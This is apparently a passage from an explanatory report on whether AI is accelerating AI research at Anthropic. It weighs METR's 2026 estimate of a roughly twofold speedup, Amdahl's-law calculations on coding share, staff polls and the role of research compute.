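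METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a competing model that Kwa built in February 2026. It applies the strict form of Amdahl's law to all of AI research, including the parts that need judgement. Kwa estimated that AI had automated 25% to 50% of the tasks by January 2026, and in most simulations the share reached 99% by the early to mid-2030s. Amdahl's law therefore doesn't rule out very rapid progress later, because the automated share can keep growing beyond coding.

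Kwa gives labour a much smaller role than Greenblatt does, with an exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35. If AI automated only coding, and coding were half of the work, research on a fixed supply of chips would go 1.07 to 1.27 times as fast. Even if AI automated 99% of all research tasks, research would go only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for a superhuman coder matches the top of Kwa's range for an AI that does nearly everything. Kwa's model still predicts enormous growth in research output by 2035, because compute keeps growing while automation spreads.

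## What acceleration measured inside AI companies implies

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, faster coding alone should produce a much smaller increase.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

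The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR learned when most employees got access to each of these models. Those dates matter because a model can help with research before the public sees it. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

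Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR's judgement may therefore be better supported than the public evidence suggests. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

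Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Its public report in August said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, as Brinsa reports.

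### The index behind the estimate

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The original index combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. A single benchmark stops being useful for this once models solve nearly all of its tasks, because further improvement no longer raises the score.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the way the index converts benchmark results into points. When METR varied its assumption about the mix of easy and hard tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

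An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose three models, released six months apart, solve 50%, 73% and 88% of a set of tasks. The gains are 23 points and then 15, so progress seems to slow. On a logarithmic scale of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), the same scores are about 0, 1 and 2, so progress is steady. If the last tasks are far harder than the others, the second gain may be the larger advance.

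It is also unclear whether the trend changed or the scores jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend because they continue the steeper rise. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it is.

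The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The lower figure matters in either case because researchers at other companies also use coding agents. If faster coding were the main cause, progress should have accelerated there too.

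The other companies' indexes don't yet give a clear answer. Google DeepMind's index stayed close to a straight line until Gemini 4 Argon, the model described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). With only one model above the line, it is too early to tell whether this is a faster trend or a single jump. OpenAI tracks its index, OpenAI ECI, alongside two other research outputs, lines of code changed and experiments. Measuring these separately is sensible because OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its researchers' growing activity. If the companies' indexes include different benchmarks, equal slopes may not mean equal progress.

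METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also thought that factors other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

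If AI caused 80% of the increase over the old pace, an overall speedup of 1.9 implies a speedup of 1.72 from AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation gives 1.32 for the estimate that covers all developers.

### From coding share to overall progress

If coding makes up half of researchers' work and becomes instant, strict Amdahl's law gives a researcher uplift of 2. With a fixed supply of experiment compute, Greenblatt's exponents translate that uplift into software progress that is 1.46 times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress and training compute for the other half, overall progress is 1.23 times as fast (0.5 × 1.46 + 0.5).

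More generous assumptions raise the result only a little:

| Coding share f | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall, if software is half of progress | Overall, if software is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1.44 |

Every figure in the last two columns is well below 1.72, so under these assumptions faster coding can't produce the acceleration in METR's main analysis. But 1.32, the part due to AI in the estimate for all developers, falls within the range of these figures. Real coding agents also take time to work. If coding took half of researchers' time and became ten times faster, overall progress would be only 1.19 times as fast.

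Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also predicted a small speedup for 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3 times. That range includes the 1.23 times calculated from Amdahl's law.

The timing also counts against an explanation based on coding. The steeper trend in AECI starts in October 2025, but in the last quarter of that year Anthropic's staff were producing only 2.5 times as much code as before. Even if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work were 1, that would imply a researcher uplift of 1.58 and, if software accounts for half of progress, overall progress 1.14 times as fast. Improvements that researchers find with AI's help also reach the index only when a later model includes them. Either something other than coding agents contributed at the start, as METR also believes, or the early part of the rise was a recovery from the slow stretch.

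### Cotra's calculation in reverse

Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), works backwards from the measured acceleration to the researcher uplift that would be needed to produce it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts with AI doubling the pace of overall progress. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so the whole increase has to come from software, which Cotra estimates would have to progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure applies if software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), and the higher one if it accounts for half. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

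The next step assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Software progress then grows with the square root of researcher uplift, so a 2x to 3x speedup requires a 4x to 9x uplift.

Cotra thinks the uplift must be higher by now, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI, companies made up for this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. Suppose a few months of faster progress have made the next improvement take a quarter more research effort than it otherwise would have. To keep software progress at 2.5 times its old pace, research effort then has to be about 3.1 times its old level (2.5 × 1.25), which requires an uplift of about 9.8. Cotra guesses about 10, with much higher and lower values also plausible.

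If instant coding accounted for all of a researcher uplift R, the coding share would have to be 1 − 1/R. That is 75% for an uplift of 4, 89% for 9, and 90% for 10. Estimates of the coding share for people who run experiments are only 50% to 60%.

Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The next table repeats the calculation for several estimates of it, attributing 80% of each increase to AI and using Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55. The first number in each range applies if software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress, and the second applies if it accounts for half.

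| Estimate of overall acceleration | Total | Part due to AI | Researcher uplift needed | Coding share needed, if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, low figure that would not surprise it | 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 43% to 51% |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 51% to 59% |
| dprkay, jump plus steeper slope | 1.63 | 1.50 | 2.8 to 3.6 | 64% to 72% |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 74% to 80% |
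| METR, high figure that would not surprise it | 3 | 2.6 | 9.3 to 13.6 | 89% to 93% |

An acceleration of 1.3 or 1.4 is compatible with strict Amdahl's law and a coding share of half or a little more. With that coding share, an acceleration of 1.9 would require that AI also helps with other work, that code can replace some of that work, or that experiment compute has grown faster than before. METR's 80% refers to October 2026, while the index trend covers the whole preceding year. If AI's share was smaller on average over that year, a lower uplift would explain the trend.

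The doubling also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

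### What staff report about their own speed

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Earlier answers were much lower. *wunan's shortform* cites a median of 2 and a mean of over 3 among heavy users in November 2025, and the median in March 2026 was about 4.

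These polls asked different people different questions, so they can't show a reliable trend. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. If staff had in mind the tasks they do now, the 12-fold average also overstates the uplift. Suppose half of their work was coding and AI helped only with that half. A 12-fold speedup on today's tasks then corresponds to a researcher uplift of 3.4 if the elasticity between code and other work is 0.5, and 4.8 if it is 1. Those values are close to the 3.8 to 5.1 that METR's main analysis requires, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 12-fold figure is an average of emoji votes.

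Controlled measurements have shown smaller gains. The reported speedup tripled between March and October, but participants in METR's randomised pilot were only 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's staff may have had a stronger model by October. But agents do best on work like optimising a training script, so the gain in research as a whole should be smaller.

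METR had earlier criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to support the claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In its review of the report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

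The same review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully. A survey on whether a model can replace a researcher would miss a threefold or fourfold uplift from a model that falls short of that. METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

### Help with work other than coding

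The simplest explanation for an uplift above Amdahl's limit is that AI also speeds up the other half of the work. But if AI also made launching and watching runs instant, the limit for the invented 100-hour project would rise only from 2 to 2.4, still short of 3.8.

AI would therefore have to speed up analysis, planning or design as well. If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes ten times faster, an uplift of 3.8 requires all other work to be 2.3 times faster. In the invented project, the other 50 hours would have to shrink to about 21. But choosing a question and designing the experiment take 20 of those hours, and agents have shown little skill at either. If those 20 hours did not change, launching runs, analysing results and writing them up would have to drop from 30 hours to just over one.

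A reduction that large is hard to believe while people still check agents' conclusions, but smaller savings are likely. Anthropic's employees described early signs of agents working more autonomously on some parts of model training, and OpenAI's agents already handle much of the monitoring of runs. If AI made all non-coding work 1.5 times faster, a tenfold coding uplift would raise the researcher uplift to 2.6 instead of 1.82.

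Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures: how much of the work AI leads, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate compute. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. If that work took people no time and the rest went at the old pace, the researcher uplift would be only 1.35. To reach 3.8, the other 74% would also have to go 2.8 times faster.

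The two figures are consistent because Claude assists with much of that 74%. Together they imply that most of the gain in August must have come from people working faster with AI, and less from agents working alone. This may change quickly, since the agents' share was below 1% in February. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check the measure.

Researchers can also get past Amdahl's limit by trying more ideas and thinking less about each. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This is direct evidence that code replaces some planning, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is above zero.

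How much of the acceleration this explains depends on how much faster coding has become. With a coding share of one half, an uplift of 3.8 to 5.1 requires coding to be 14 to 26 times faster if σ is 1, and 28 to 81 times faster if σ is 0.75. If σ is 0.5, even instant coding gives an uplift of only 4. A coding uplift of around 20 is high but possible for Anthropic by October 2026. It is less plausible as an average for the year since October 2025, which is the period the index trend reflects.

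Help with other work and substitution can also combine. If coding is ten times faster, AI makes all other work 1.5 times faster and σ is 0.75, the researcher uplift is 3.5, a little below the 3.8 that METR's main analysis requires. None of these assumptions is extreme, so an uplift of about 3.5 by late 2026 would not mean that coding's share of the work had been over 70%.

### How much of the acceleration comes from research compute

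The calculations so far assume that experiment compute grew no faster than it would have without AI. Tadepalli argues that this assumption is unlikely to hold. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip becomes more valuable, because researchers have more ideas ready to test. Anthropic would then have a strong incentive to move chips to research.

Suppose AI multiplies researchers' productivity by K. If the price of compute stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that the company gets the most from its money by also multiplying experiment compute by K. Software progress then becomes K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that speedup comes from labour and 45% from compute.

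Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) gives the result as 44% AI and 36% research compute, with 20% unexplained. This doesn't contradict METR's confident statement about compute, which concerned only training. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to give research more chips.

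The argument greatly lowers the coding share needed to explain the measurements. METR's main analysis requires software progress to be 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. If experiment compute rises in step with researcher uplift, this takes a researcher uplift of 2.1 to 2.4, rather than 3.8 to 5.1. Under strict Amdahl's law, instant coding would give that uplift with a coding share of 52% to 59%, close to the 50% to 60% that researchers report. Coding need not be instant, since a 60% share and a tenfold coding uplift give a researcher uplift of 2.2.

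Research compute would also have to be 2.1 to 2.4 times what it would have been without AI's help. Anthropic probably had the money for this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. But research compute was already growing before October 2025 and contributing to the earlier pace, so it can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

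The weakest point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that the price of compute stays the same. A company that wants more chips for research must buy them in a tight market or take them from training and serving customers. If every doubling of research compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as costly, the formula attributes about 80% of the combined gain to labour instead of 55%. A researcher uplift of 4 would then justify only about 1.5 times as much compute. Tadepalli adds that labour's share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling, provided labour and compute complement each other more strongly than Greenblatt's formula assumes.

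Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to get 80% of the credit, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since AI companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute. METR's figure could also hold if the labour exponent were about 0.9, but Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which suggests a much lower exponent.

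Employees' comments to METR support the idea that compute became more valuable. One said they were "no longer bottlenecked on code" and that ideas and compute were now the only limits. If people and chips complement each other this strongly, the company gets much of the benefit of faster coding only if it also provides more chips.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made its researchers faster, research would not have had the extra compute without AI. METR could then be right that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, even if Tadepalli is right that AI's direct contribution to labour was only 44%. The difference would matter to regulators because, in Tadepalli's account, limiting research compute would remove much of the acceleration even if coding agents kept improving.

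Anthropic's proposed measure of compute allocation could settle much of this. If research compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation fails, and researchers must have had far more help than Amdahl's law allows from faster coding alone. If compute grew at least twice as much as the old trend implied, a coding share of 50% to 60% could account for most of the acceleration in METR's main analysis.
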